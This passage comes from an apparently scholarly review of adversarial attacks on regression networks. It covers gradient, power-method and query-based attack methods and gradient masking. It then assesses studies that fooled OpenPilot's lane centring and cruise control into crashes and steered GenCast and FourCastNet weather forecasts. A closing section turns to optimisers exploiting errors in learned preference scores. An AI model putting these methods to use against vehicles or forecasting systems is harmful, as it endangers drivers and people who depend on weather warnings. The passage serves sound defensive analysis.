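The list leaves out the case where the budget is ℓ∞ and the output change is measured in ℓ2. Balda and colleagues point out that this case is NP-hard. The best perturbation moves every input by ε or −ε, but n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations of signs. They use a greedy method that sorts the columns of J by length, gives the first a plus sign, and gives each later column whichever sign makes the running total longer. In the example, the columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) point in similar directions, so both get a plus sign and the output moves by 0.95. That is the best answer here, but the method isn't guaranteed to find the best answer for other networks.

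Balda and colleagues also simplify the problem by applying the linear approximation to the squared error instead of the output. Maximising a linear function under a norm limit is a convex problem, so it can be solved quickly and exactly, even with further convex constraints such as keeping every pixel between black and white. The iterated version takes T steps of size ε/T and recalculates the gradient at each step.

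Repeating the attack step made the most difference on the colouring network. On the autoencoder for handwritten digits, a single step based on the full Jacobian did about as well as repeated steps based on the squared error. These comparisons used only 20 images per dataset.

### Finding the worst direction without storing the Jacobian

A network's Jacobian J can be too large to store. For example, a network that turns one 680 × 480 colour image into another has nearly a million inputs and as many outputs, so J has almost a trillion entries. The power method finds the worst ℓ2 direction without storing J. It starts with a random direction v, computes JᵀJv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Multiplying by J takes a forward pass through the linearised network, and multiplying by Jᵀ takes a backward pass.

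In the two-input example, the first round turns (1, 0) into (25, 20) before rescaling, and the second gives a multiple of (1025, 1000), which is nearly parallel to (1, 1). With a budget of 0.1, one round increases the output change from 0.5 to 0.667, and the maximum is 0.671. Each round shrinks the unwanted part of the vector, along (1, −1), by a factor of 45/5 = 9 relative to the rest. The method converges more slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close together.

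PGD does nearly the same calculation as the power method. If the attacker maximizes the squared distance from the clean prediction, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)), which equals 2JᵀJδ as long as the perturbation stays on one linear piece. A very large step followed by projection replaces δ with this vector, rescaled to the budget, just as one round of the power method does. Roth and colleagues prove the equivalence for the scores inside a classifier, but their argument uses only the Jacobian, so it also holds for a regression network with several outputs. With smaller steps, PGD keeps part of the old perturbation and turns towards the worst direction more slowly.

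With a single output, JᵀJδ always points along the gradient, so one round is enough, and further steps help only where the network bends.

### The attack compared with random noise

On all four of Gupta and colleagues' tabular datasets, an attack with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 did far more damage than Gaussian noise of the same size. Doubling the perturbation roughly doubled the average change in the predictions on every dataset (e.g. from 0.0118 to 0.0240 for flights), so these networks behave almost linearly over perturbations of this size.

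Gupta and colleagues also compared budgets in different norms on the flight data, where the clean error was 0.0092. Binary noise moves every input by the same amount in a random direction.

| Budget of 0.1 in | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, binary noise | Error, attack | Average movement, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 | 0.0185 | 0.0095 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0118 |
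| ℓ∞ | 0.0105 | 0.0130 | 0.0311 | 0.0220 |

The last column shows how far each attack moves the prediction. In a nearly linear model, this distance is the budget times the largest absolute slope for the ℓ1 attack, the length of the gradient for the ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute slopes for the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ1 attack changes only one input but moves the prediction 81 per cent as far as the ℓ2 attack, so that input accounts for most of the network's sensitivity.

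Roy and colleagues measure this concentration with an "effective perturbation dimension", the square of the sum of the Jacobian's column lengths divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one input matters and n if all n matter equally. For the flight network, the averages in the table give a dimension of about (0.0220/0.0118)² = 3.5, so the network is about as exposed as one with three or four equally sensitive inputs. The heat-exchanger networks, which have 102 inputs each, range from 1.02 to about 32.

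The abalone result is harder to explain. The attack moved predictions 14 times as far as Gaussian noise did (0.72 against 0.05), but a nearly linear model with about ten inputs should show a ratio of about 4. Gupta and colleagues' budget can account for the covariance of the inputs, which allows a larger perturbation when the attack moves correlated features together, such as an abalone's length and weight. If the noise did not have the same allowance, the two perturbations were not the same size.

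### Attacking only some of the inputs

An attacker may control only some inputs. Gupta and colleagues set the Jacobian's columns for the other inputs to zero before solving the problem. Solving the full problem first and then deleting the forbidden changes gives a worse result. In the two-input example, an attacker who controls only the first input should change it by the full ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which moves the output by 0.5. Deleting the second input's change from the full solution leaves a change of 0.071 in the first input, which moves the output by only 0.35. With more inputs and several outputs, even rescaling the remaining changes to the full budget may not give the best direction.

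Restricting the attack to some of the inputs made little difference on these datasets. Leaving out the categorical features, such as the airline, hardly changed the results for the abalone or flight data. Attacking three of the four power-plant inputs instead of all four reduced the average movement of the predictions from 0.0040 to 0.0034. On the wine data, attacking 8 of the 11 inputs moved predictions slightly further (0.13) than attacking all of them (0.12). An attacker who controls all 11 inputs can leave three of them unchanged, so unless the difference is a rounding effect, the single-step attack did not find the worst perturbation.

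In other cases the attacker may change only a few inputs but can choose which ones. An ℓ1 budget leads to a single changed input, which in a grey image is one pixel. A colour pixel has three values, so Balda and colleagues group the inputs by pixel, find the most damaging change to each group, and keep the worst of these. To attack several pixels, they repeat this, optionally excluding pixels they have already changed. Their autoencoder for small colour photographs withstood changes to one pixel, but changing 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels degraded the output far more than random changes to 100 pixels did.

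### Pushing the prediction to a chosen value

To move a prediction up by at least t, an attacker can minimise

max{f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0}

This loss falls steadily as the output rises and is zero once the output has risen by t. Until then its gradient is −∇f, so it does not vanish when the clean prediction is exact. If the network is nearly linear, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that raises the output by t has length about t/‖∇f‖.

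Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) used this loss in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* to attack models that estimate a driver's drowsiness, or a person's reaction time, from electrical recordings of the brain. They tried two attacks, each meant to raise the model's output by 0.2. The first took 25 small sign steps. The second minimised the length of the perturbation plus a multiple of the loss, and searched for the best multiple. Both succeeded on about 99 to 100 per cent of recordings. On a small neural network that estimated drowsiness, the second attack's perturbations were a third as long as the first's (0.59 compared with 1.73), because sign steps also change inputs that have little effect on the output.

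Random noise at least as long as the attacks never succeeded and left the average prediction unchanged to four decimal places. This is largely because the inputs contain so many numbers. One second of a 32-channel signal, with 250 readings per second on each channel, contains 8,000 numbers, so by the √n rule, random noise should move the output about 90 times less than an attack of the same length.

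Models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions are vulnerable too. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks a linear model that predicts a probability distribution for house values in California. At an attack intensity of 0.2, the typical gap between the model's average prediction and the attacker's target fell from 2.27 to 0.36. The paper also describes attacks that steer the whole distribution, which can make predictions look more or less certain than they should.

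When a network has several outputs, the attacker can choose a target value for each one. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* sets its target by mirroring a day's electricity prices around their average, so the attack tries to make expensive hours look cheap and vice versa. *FABLE* (2025) uses a chosen weather forecast as its target. An attacker may be unable to reach all the target values at once, even if they could reach each one separately. In the two-input example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is enough to raise the first output by 0.3, but doing so without changing the second output requires the perturbation (0.1, −0.08), whose length of 0.128 exceeds the budget.

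### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who can only submit inputs can estimate the slopes from the answers. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which changes the input slightly in both directions and compares the outputs:

slope for input i ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only input i and h is a small distance. A full gradient takes two queries per input, or 204 for a heat-exchanger network and about 300,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. For large inputs, attackers estimate the gradient from a limited number of random directions, or use random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the error grows. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that a successful attack on a classifier usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based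 Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks are generally stronger when a classifier returns its scores and not just a category. Attackers always have this advantage against regression models, because these models output numbers rather than categories.

Roy and colleagues used differential evolution, which doesn't need slopes. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each listing which inputs to change and their new values. To create a new candidate, it takes the difference between two existing ones, multiplies it by a random factor, and adds the result to the best candidate so far. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the prediction further. To alter one input, the search uses 40 candidates for up to 150 generations, or about 6,000 queries. Altering ten inputs takes up to ten times as many.

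In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the perturbation on a substitute model and may never need to query the target. Meng and colleagues found that perturbations made for their neural network also raised a linear model's outputs considerably, and vice versa, though the effect was weaker than on the model they were made for. Results vary with the substitute. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) cites an attack on an image-quality model whose effect, measured by rank correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by 0.115 between two substitutes.

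Roy and colleagues report that only 2 to 36 per cent of their single-input attacks transferred to another network at a tolerance of 30 per cent, and conclude that a combination of different networks would be more robust. The detailed figures support this for only one of the four networks. Attacks made for that network exceeded the tolerance 83 per cent of the time on the network itself and at most 6.4 per cent of the time on the others. But attacks made for NOMAD, another of the networks, exceeded it 9.1 per cent of the time on NOMAD and 36.4 per cent on a different network. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably included only 11 attacks. Most single-input attacks change the fluid's speed or temperature, which any accurate model must respond to, so some attacks should transfer.

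### Keeping tabular data plausible

PGD treats every input as a number that can move freely. On a table of houses, it might report 3.1 bedrooms, change the year of construction, or raise the floor area of each storey without raising the total. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe four kinds of constraint that prevent this:

- some features cannot change
- each feature has an upper and a lower limit
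- each feature has a type, such as a whole number or a category
- some features depend on others, as a total depends on its parts

Their attack subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken constraint. After each step, it repairs features that depend on others, for example by recalculating the total floor area. It starts from both the original input and a random one, and halves its step size when progress stalls. If the final input still breaks a constraint, the attack counts as a failure. *CaFA* (2025) similarly adapts PGD to respect the constraints of a database.

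These attacks target classifiers, but their constraints apply only to the inputs, so an attacker could keep the constraints for a regression model and optimize the model's output instead of the classification loss. Few researchers have studied attacks on regression models for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that this is because there are few datasets, attackers have less often had a reason to target regression, and classification is simpler.

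How robust a network appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. One of Simonetto and colleagues' credit-scoring networks kept its accuracy of 68.3 per cent under an earlier constrained version of PGD, but their new version reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Testing with only the earlier attack would have made the network seem perfectly robust. On network-traffic data with 360 constraints, none of the gradient attacks they compared lowered any model's accuracy, which could mean that the constraints protect these models or that the attacks are still too weak.

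### Flat gradients and false safety

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients are of little use for finding them. Suppose a valuation model rounds its answers to the nearest £1,000. The slope of its output is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack fails and the network appears safe. But an owner who misreports the distance to the station by a kilometre still gains about £30,000. An attacker can get around this by using the gradient of the unrounded output, or by estimating slopes over larger changes in the input.

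The 0.01-wide ramp from an earlier section also stops a gradient attack that starts at x = 0.98, because the slope there is zero. With a budget of 0.05, a random start has a 30 per cent chance of landing on or beyond the ramp, so at least one of ten random starts will do so 97 per cent of the time. When a network has many inputs, random starts rarely reach a narrow ramp.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies three causes of masking: operations whose gradients are missing or wrong, randomness when the model is in use, and gradients that become too small or too large to use. It examined the nine defences at a major 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on masking.

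Roy and colleagues found signs of the problem in regression. One of their networks, POD-DeepONet, builds its output from 32 fixed patterns. At a tolerance of 30 per cent, PGD succeeded against it in at most 6 per cent of cases, while differential evolution succeeded in 34 per cent. PGD also caused smaller average errors than random changes did, at 2 to 6 per cent compared with 5 to 18 per cent. Roy and colleagues attribute this to nearly flat gradients, but PGD's settings may also have contributed. It took 100 steps of size 0.01. If each step moves an input by at most that much, the attack can cover only half of the allowed range, which is two standard deviations wide. On NOMAD, whose gradients are smoother, PGD succeeded in 82 per cent of cases and differential evolution in 66 per cent when both could change ten inputs, so a careful test needs both kinds of attack.

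*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the usual checks for gradient masking. Gradient attacks should do better than gradient-free ones, more steps and larger budgets should raise the success rate, and an attack with no budget limit should always succeed. POD-DeepONet fails the first check, because gradient attacks on it do no better than gradient-free ones. A regression model can fail the last check without gradient masking, because some outputs have a limited range and their error may never exceed a large tolerance.

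A network that fails a check probably has masked gradients, but passing every check is only weak evidence against masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, present a case that passes a widely used set of five checks even though masking could still be the main source of its apparent robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and warns that when attacks fail, an effective one may not have been found yet.

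## Whether the sensitivity can be exploited in driving and forecasting systems

Most of the attacks described so far end with a wrong number on a computer. For that number to cause harm, an attacker has to meet five conditions:

1. The attacker can reach the model's input, which may come from a road, a camera feed or a weather satellite.
2. The attacker knows enough about the model, or can learn enough, to choose a damaging change.
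3. The change still works when the attacker makes it in the physical world or in the data feed.
4. The error survives later processing, such as a limit on how fast a car can steer.
5. No person or safety system corrects the error in time.

The dishonest homeowner easily meets the first four of the five conditions, so only a surveyor who checks can stop the fraud. Driving and forecasting systems are harder to attack. If each condition held in 80 per cent of attempts, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 33 per cent. Most studies test one or two of the conditions and assume the rest, so a success rate of 100 per cent usually means that the attack always works when the assumed conditions hold.

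In research on attacks against driving systems, the kind of test matters as much as the attack's success rate. With recorded images, researchers compare a network's output with and without an attack, but the output does not control a car. In a closed-loop simulation, every steering or braking decision changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up or correct themselves. Tests on a real vehicle add real cameras, brakes and road surfaces, but they are dangerous and therefore rare.

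### Fog on recorded images

Machiraju and Balasubramanian used only recorded images to test two networks that predict the steering wheel angle from a small picture of the road. They trained their fog generator to change the predicted angle by at least 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. On test images, the fog changed the two networks' predictions by 1.81 and 1.88 radians on average. In a typical car the steering wheel turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so an error of 1.8 radians would turn the front wheels by about 7 degrees. If the error lasted for 10 metres of driving, the car would move more than 2 metres sideways.

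No attacker could produce this fog, because the generator redraws the whole picture and nobody can arrange real fog to match. The study is more useful as a test of how bad weather affects steering networks, and much of the error would probably occur without an attacker. Machiraju and Balasubramanian also trained a generator to add fog without trying to change the steering. Predictions on the two kinds of fog differed by an average of 1.09 radians for one network and 0.76 for the other. If all these averages come from the same images, the ordinary fog must have moved the predictions by an average of at least 0.7 and 1.1 radians, respectively.

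Retraining the networks on foggy images reduced the average deviation to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. The test fog came from the same kind of generator as the training fog, so real fog might still cause larger errors.

### A patch on the road

Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. Researchers at Tencent got Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane marked with white stickers where the road had no real lane lines. Stickers like these might mislead a human driver too.

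Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, attacked OpenPilot on roads with lane lines. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. Its regression network predicts the positions of points along the lane lines, and a separate controller computes the steering. The attack is a large printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker can study the same software and record camera images of the target road, which is reasonable because OpenPilot's code is public and anyone can drive along a public road.

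A single wrong prediction barely moves the car, because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 miles per hour, an error lasting one camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If the steering keeps turning the same way at the maximum rate, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time. In a typical car it would reach about half a metre after 0.9 seconds.

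The patch therefore has to mislead the network in frame after frame, even though the car's drift keeps changing the camera's view. To design such a patch, Sato and colleagues calculated the drift with a simple model of the car's motion and warped the recorded images to match each new position. Parts of the controller have no usable gradient, so they could not follow the gradient of the steering angle. Instead, they used the gradient of the predicted path to try to bend the path to one side.

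Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips of real driving and tried to push the car left and right in each, for 80 cases in total. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long drivers take to react to a hazard. This meant moving 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The faintest patches succeeded in 78 of the 80 cases and the two more visible kinds in all 80, after about 0.9 seconds on average. These tests combined real images with simulated motion.

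In a full driving simulator, the attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. In a real car, Sato and colleagues replayed a recorded attack inside the system, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its automatic emergency braking was on. This is good evidence that a real car's controls and brakes can fail to prevent a crash once the system makes such an error, but it doesn't show that the car's camera would misread a printed patch at full speed.

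Sato and colleagues also asked 100 people whether they would take over the driving when they saw the patch. Fewer than 25 per cent would have done so before the most visible patch took effect.

### A warning in the confidence score

OpenPilot's network already gives each predicted lane line a confidence score, which can reveal this attack. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) found that the score drops sharply as the car approaches the patch but stays fairly steady under ineffective noise.

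The original software averages the lane lines with a separately predicted path, and gives the lines less weight when their confidence score is low. This helps the attacker because the patch both lowers that score and bends the predicted path, so the car relies more on the bent path.

Jiao and colleagues' version runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the answers to help estimate how uncertain the lane lines are. When confidence is low, it steers within cautious limits, reuses the most confident prediction from the last 0.35 seconds, and brakes. In closed-loop simulations, the largest sideways deviation fell from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres, which kept the car in its lane.

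These tests used patches made with Sato and colleagues' method, which is not designed to keep the confidence score high. An attacker who also aimed for a high score might get past the defence.

### A false distance to the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic. OpenPilot's version uses a network to estimate the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered the camera images so that the car ahead seemed further away. They changed only the part of the image that showed that car, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

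The attack calculates these changes while the car is moving and inserts them before the images reach the network, so the attacker must already have broken into the car's software or its internal communications. Zhou and colleagues mention a screen or projector aimed at the back of the car ahead as a physical alternative, but their experiments used altered software.

In four simulated high-risk scenarios, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour approached a slower one from 75 metres away. With no driver or safety system to intervene, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Random pixel changes at the same moments caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of runs, and optimised changes at random moments caused them in 3.5 per cent. The attack therefore needs good timing as well as a well-chosen perturbation. It starts only when the gap is short and the car is closing in.

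Zhou and colleagues then added limits on acceleration and braking commands, and a simulated driver who notices certain warning signs at once and brakes 2.5 seconds later. They tested these together with three versions of emergency braking.

| Emergency braking | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Switched off | 82.6% |
| Uses the altered camera images | 82.6% |
| Uses its own unaltered camera | 48.7% |

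The study's 82.6 per cent success rate therefore applies only to cars whose emergency braking is switched off or receives the altered images. It also assumes that the simulated driver reacts to the altered image itself only if the average change exceeds 15 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues lowered this threshold to 1 per cent, the success rate fell to 20.4 per cent, and at 0.5 per cent to zero. In a separate survey, 30 people found the changes almost imperceptible.

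The 48.7 per cent is hard to explain. According to the study's formula, full braking at 60 miles per hour begins when the car is 2.7 seconds from a collision. If the car ahead is travelling at 35 miles per hour, the gap is then about 30 metres, and hard braking needs less than 10 metres of that gap to match its speed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attack changes the car's motion so gradually that the brakes react too late. But a braking system that receives correct distances should still react in time, so something else in the simulation may have delayed it.

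An attacker with this much access could also change the acceleration commands directly. With emergency braking switched off, a carefully limited version of this attack succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs, almost the same rate as altering the images. With emergency braking that shared the cruise control's camera, the same attack succeeded in only 20.3 per cent, because the brakes still received correct images. Altering the images corrupts the input to both systems, so the adversarial example gives the attacker a large advantage mainly when the cruise control and the brakes depend on the same camera.

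Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack with a real car, a 2020 Lexus running OpenPilot. When it was parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, the attack raised the estimate by an average of 15.3 metres, but in that test the altered images went to a copy of the network that did not control the car.

In the final test, the network that received the altered images did control the Lexus. The car approached a dummy made of plastic pipe, with a photograph of a car's rear attached to the back. Without the attack, the Lexus slowed and followed the dummy at about 5 miles per hour. With the attack, it hit the dummy even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, which is less than the usual estimate of a driver's reaction time. This is stronger evidence that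 altered images can cause a real crash than any simulation provides. However, the attack depended on access to the car's software, and the Lexus was approaching a dummy at low speed.

### Which interventions prevent accidents

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after an attack has fooled the network. They used a newer version of OpenPilot in a different simulator and added errors directly to the network's outputs, with sizes based on the two earlier attacks. For example, a car less than 20 metres ahead appeared 38 metres further away than it was. Chen and colleagues point out that only some real patches cause dangerous errors, so the study's accident rates apply only to successful attacks.

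They ran 120 simulations for each of three errors: a false distance to the car ahead, a false curve in the road, and both together. Every one of these runs ended in an accident when there were no interventions. Even without an attack, the software had 12 accidents in 120 runs, 10 of them in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly brakes to a stop.

The table shows the percentage of accidents that each set of interventions prevented.

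| Interventions | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver and command limits | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Driver, command limits, braking with false data | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Driver, command limits, braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53 | 52 |
| Braking with its own sensor only | 100 | 41 | 42 |

In one study, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that about half of their attacks still succeeded. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the studies used different software versions, speeds and simulators. Both found that an independent sensor helps a great deal, but real emergency brakes are less dependable than simulated ones. Sato and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid 60 per cent of crashes.

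Steering errors are harder to correct. Emergency braking does not steer, so it prevented lane departures only when it stopped the car in time. A driver who reacts quickly helps more. The driver alone prevented 78 per cent of the accidents caused by a false curve when reacting within 1 second, but only 40 per cent when taking 3.5 seconds.

The driver alone did better against the combined error (69 per cent) than the driver and safety systems together (50 to 52 per cent). Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. The table does not support this explanation, because adding only the command limits cut the rate to 38 per cent, and adding emergency braking then raised it. The limits cap how hard the software can brake, and in the simulation they may have restricted the driver as well.

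### Altered weather observations

Weather models are regression networks with very large inputs and outputs. GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one. Repeating this gives a forecast several days ahead. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks a version of GenCast in which each state contains more than 5 million numbers, such as the temperature and wind at points on a grid.

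The attack assumes white-box access, which is realistic because the developers of GenCast and many other leading weather models have published the weights. If developers stopped publishing them, the attack would become much harder, because a weather service produces a new forecast only about every 12 hours and an attacker who needed 1,000 queries would have to wait about 500 days.

GenCast is also hard to attack with gradients. It starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps. Calculating a gradient through all of them takes too much computing power, so Imgrund and colleagues used two larger steps instead. Two earlier single-step attacks on similar models never produced a forecast of extreme wind or rain in the same tests.

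The researchers chose 100 large population centres, picked a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the model's input from two days before that time. They aimed to make the model falsely forecast extreme wind, heat or rain, meaning a departure from normal in roughly the top 1 per cent. They limited the noise to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the weather state estimated once new observations arrive. On average, false extremes of wind and temperature needed a noise level of about 0.08 per cent, and extreme rain needed less than 0.05 per cent.

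At the full 0.25 per cent, the average effects were enormous:

- wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second
- temperature rose by 24.6 °C
- rainfall over 12 hours rose by 221 millimetres

Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the percentages describe the size of the added noise. The attack can change every number on the grid by a tiny amount, so the share of values changed may be close to 100 per cent.

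The attack can also hide real events. Imgrund and colleagues altered forecast inputs from two and a half days before three past disasters peaked. The forecast rain from Cyclone Amphan disappeared from the target region, and Hurricane Katrina's predicted path moved away from New Orleans. The 2006 European heat wave also disappeared, but the altered forecast showed temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question.

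The evidence is weakest on whether an attacker could produce the necessary change in the model's input by falsifying observations. Weather services use data assimilation to combine observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations with an earlier forecast. Imgrund and colleagues altered the resulting grid directly, whereas a real attacker would have to alter the observations before assimilation. Because about 100 satellites contribute data, they estimate that an average one could have more influence than their noise limit allows. But the attack needs a particular pattern across millions of numbers, and they did not show that false readings from one satellite could produce it. A real attacker might also have to keep altering the data until the target date, because each new forecast uses fresh observations.

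### A targeted change to a 24-hour forecast

In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an earlier weather model with 20 variables on a finer grid. They also assumed white-box access and altered the model's starting state directly. They tried to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather five days ahead.

When Arif and colleagues put no limit on the perturbation, the altered forecast resembled the target more than the true weather 24 hours ahead. Changing only the temperature near the ground gave similar results. When they limited the changes to South America, the forecast there changed, but the temperatures did not match the target. They suggest that the model mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change.

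The paper describes both restricted perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The total length of the global temperature perturbation was 0.565 times that of the noise, and the South American one was 0.105 times as long. This comparison makes the attacks look subtler than they are, because the noise covers all 20 variables across the globe while the attacks change only one. At the temperatures it altered, the global attack was about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardised units, so the attack typically changed each temperature by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The South American attack covered about 6 per cent of the grid and was about twice as large as the noise there.

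This attack is therefore much less subtle than the one on GenCast. It shows that an attacker who can rewrite the starting temperatures can steer the forecast, though the same would be true to some extent of a physics-based model.

### Chaos and chosen errors

The real atmosphere is also sensitive to its starting state. Small differences grow until two forecasts that began almost identically describe different weather. Meteorologists therefore run ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states or with different random choices, and use the spread among them to judge how certain a forecast is.

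Ordinary error growth cannot explain the results for GenCast. Errors in the position and strength of large weather systems typically take a day or two to double. Every forecast also starts with natural errors much larger than the attack's noise, yet two-day forecasts are usually good. The attack does more damage because the attacker chooses the direction of the error. By the √n rule, a chosen perturbation of 10 million numbers can move a linear model's output about 3,000 times as far as random noise of the same magnitude.

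A chosen perturbation would also affect the real atmosphere more than a random one. A small change in the winds around a hurricane can alter its path, and an accurate model should respond to that change. As with the heat exchanger, researchers could distinguish this natural sensitivity from a flaw in the network by running the altered inputs through a physics-based model. Neither weather study reports this test.

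The largest effects almost certainly come from the network. A rise of 24.6 °C would take a city from 30 °C to nearly 55 °C, close to the highest air temperature ever recorded on Earth, and a tiny change in the atmosphere two days earlier could not cause that.

### Whether anyone would notice

Weather services already check whether observations agree with their neighbours, with earlier readings and with the expected value. These checks are meant to catch faulty instruments, and Imgrund and colleagues argue that the checks would miss such small changes. To test a stronger defence, they assumed that the defender knows the exact amount of natural noise and looks for any increase. They tried this defence against attacks just strong enough to produce a false extreme.

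| Attack | Detected, wind | Detected, temperature | Detected, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker (earlier method) | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM (earlier method) | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

The evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not a workable defence. The low detection rates apply to noise levels of about 0.08 per cent or less, not to the 0.25 per cent that produced the very large effects. The test also measures only the total amount of noise, not its pattern. A defender with the same model could look for noise that lines up with the directions in which the forecast is most sensitive, and might detect much more.

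Arif and colleagues did not test their attack against any detector. They required the altered temperatures to stay within a realistic range and vary smoothly across the map, and treated this as evidence that the attack would be hard to notice. Someone glancing at a smooth map may miss the changes, but a weather service would also compare the map with its own observations.

Forecasters can also compare the network's forecast with one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues object that a service which does this only when the network predicts extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm, but a service could avoid this by always running both models. They also object that a disagreement would not prove an attack, since the network is sometimes right before the physics-based model is. Even so, a large disagreement about a hurricane's path is reason enough to check the data.

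### Electricity and other time series

Power grid operators forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and an error can leave them with too little or too much power. An attacker could profit from such errors without causing a blackout, for example by trading on their effect on electricity prices.

Imgrund and colleagues review several earlier attacks on forecasts of electricity demand and wind power, in which the attacker can directly change either the weather forecast that the power model uses or the records of past generation. Each study covers one forecasting goal in one region. The attack described earlier that makes expensive hours look cheap also alters a price model's input data. These attacks require changing far fewer numbers than an attack on global weather forecasting, but the attacker must first get into a company's data feed.

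An attacker could in principle alter weather observations to produce a false temperature forecast, which would then mislead an electricity-demand model. The effect of the altered observations would have to survive data assimilation, the weather model and any corrections by forecasters before it reached the power company. The weather studies mention energy as a possible target but do not test this attack.

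### Attacks outside research

None of these driving or weather studies documents a malicious adversarial attack outside research. Arif and colleagues cite the closest case, a 2014 breach in which hackers compromised four websites of the US weather agency NOAA and temporarily disrupted its satellite images. The breach shows that attackers can reach weather data systems, but it was an ordinary computer intrusion, and nobody has reported that the hackers tried to mislead a forecasting model.

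The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack to look like noise, human error or an accident, and crash investigators might not keep or examine the camera images that would reveal it. Still, most attackers have easier options. Someone who has broken into a car's software can often do as much harm by changing its commands, and someone who controls a weather data feed can switch it off. An adversarial example is worth the effort mainly when the attacker needs the system to keep working and appear normal.

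## Optimisers that exploit errors in learned scores

A regression network can make large errors even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Engineers train networks to predict how well a design will work, and AI developers train them to predict which answers people will prefer. Both then search for the input with the highest predicted score. The search tends to find inputs that the network overrates, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

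### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

We can write a prediction as f(x) = g(x) + e(x), where g is the true score and e is the network's error. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate designs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10. The network's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 5 and are unrelated to the true scores. If both follow normal distributions, the design with the highest prediction will typically have a predicted score 36 points above the average design but a true score only 29 points above it, because choosing the highest prediction favours designs with positive errors. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 20, the chosen design will typically have a predicted score 72 points above average and a true score only 14 above, although the best available design is about 32 above.

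A gradient search has the same problem, because the slope of f is the slope of g plus the slope of e. A deliberate attacker climbs the same function, but over a smaller region:

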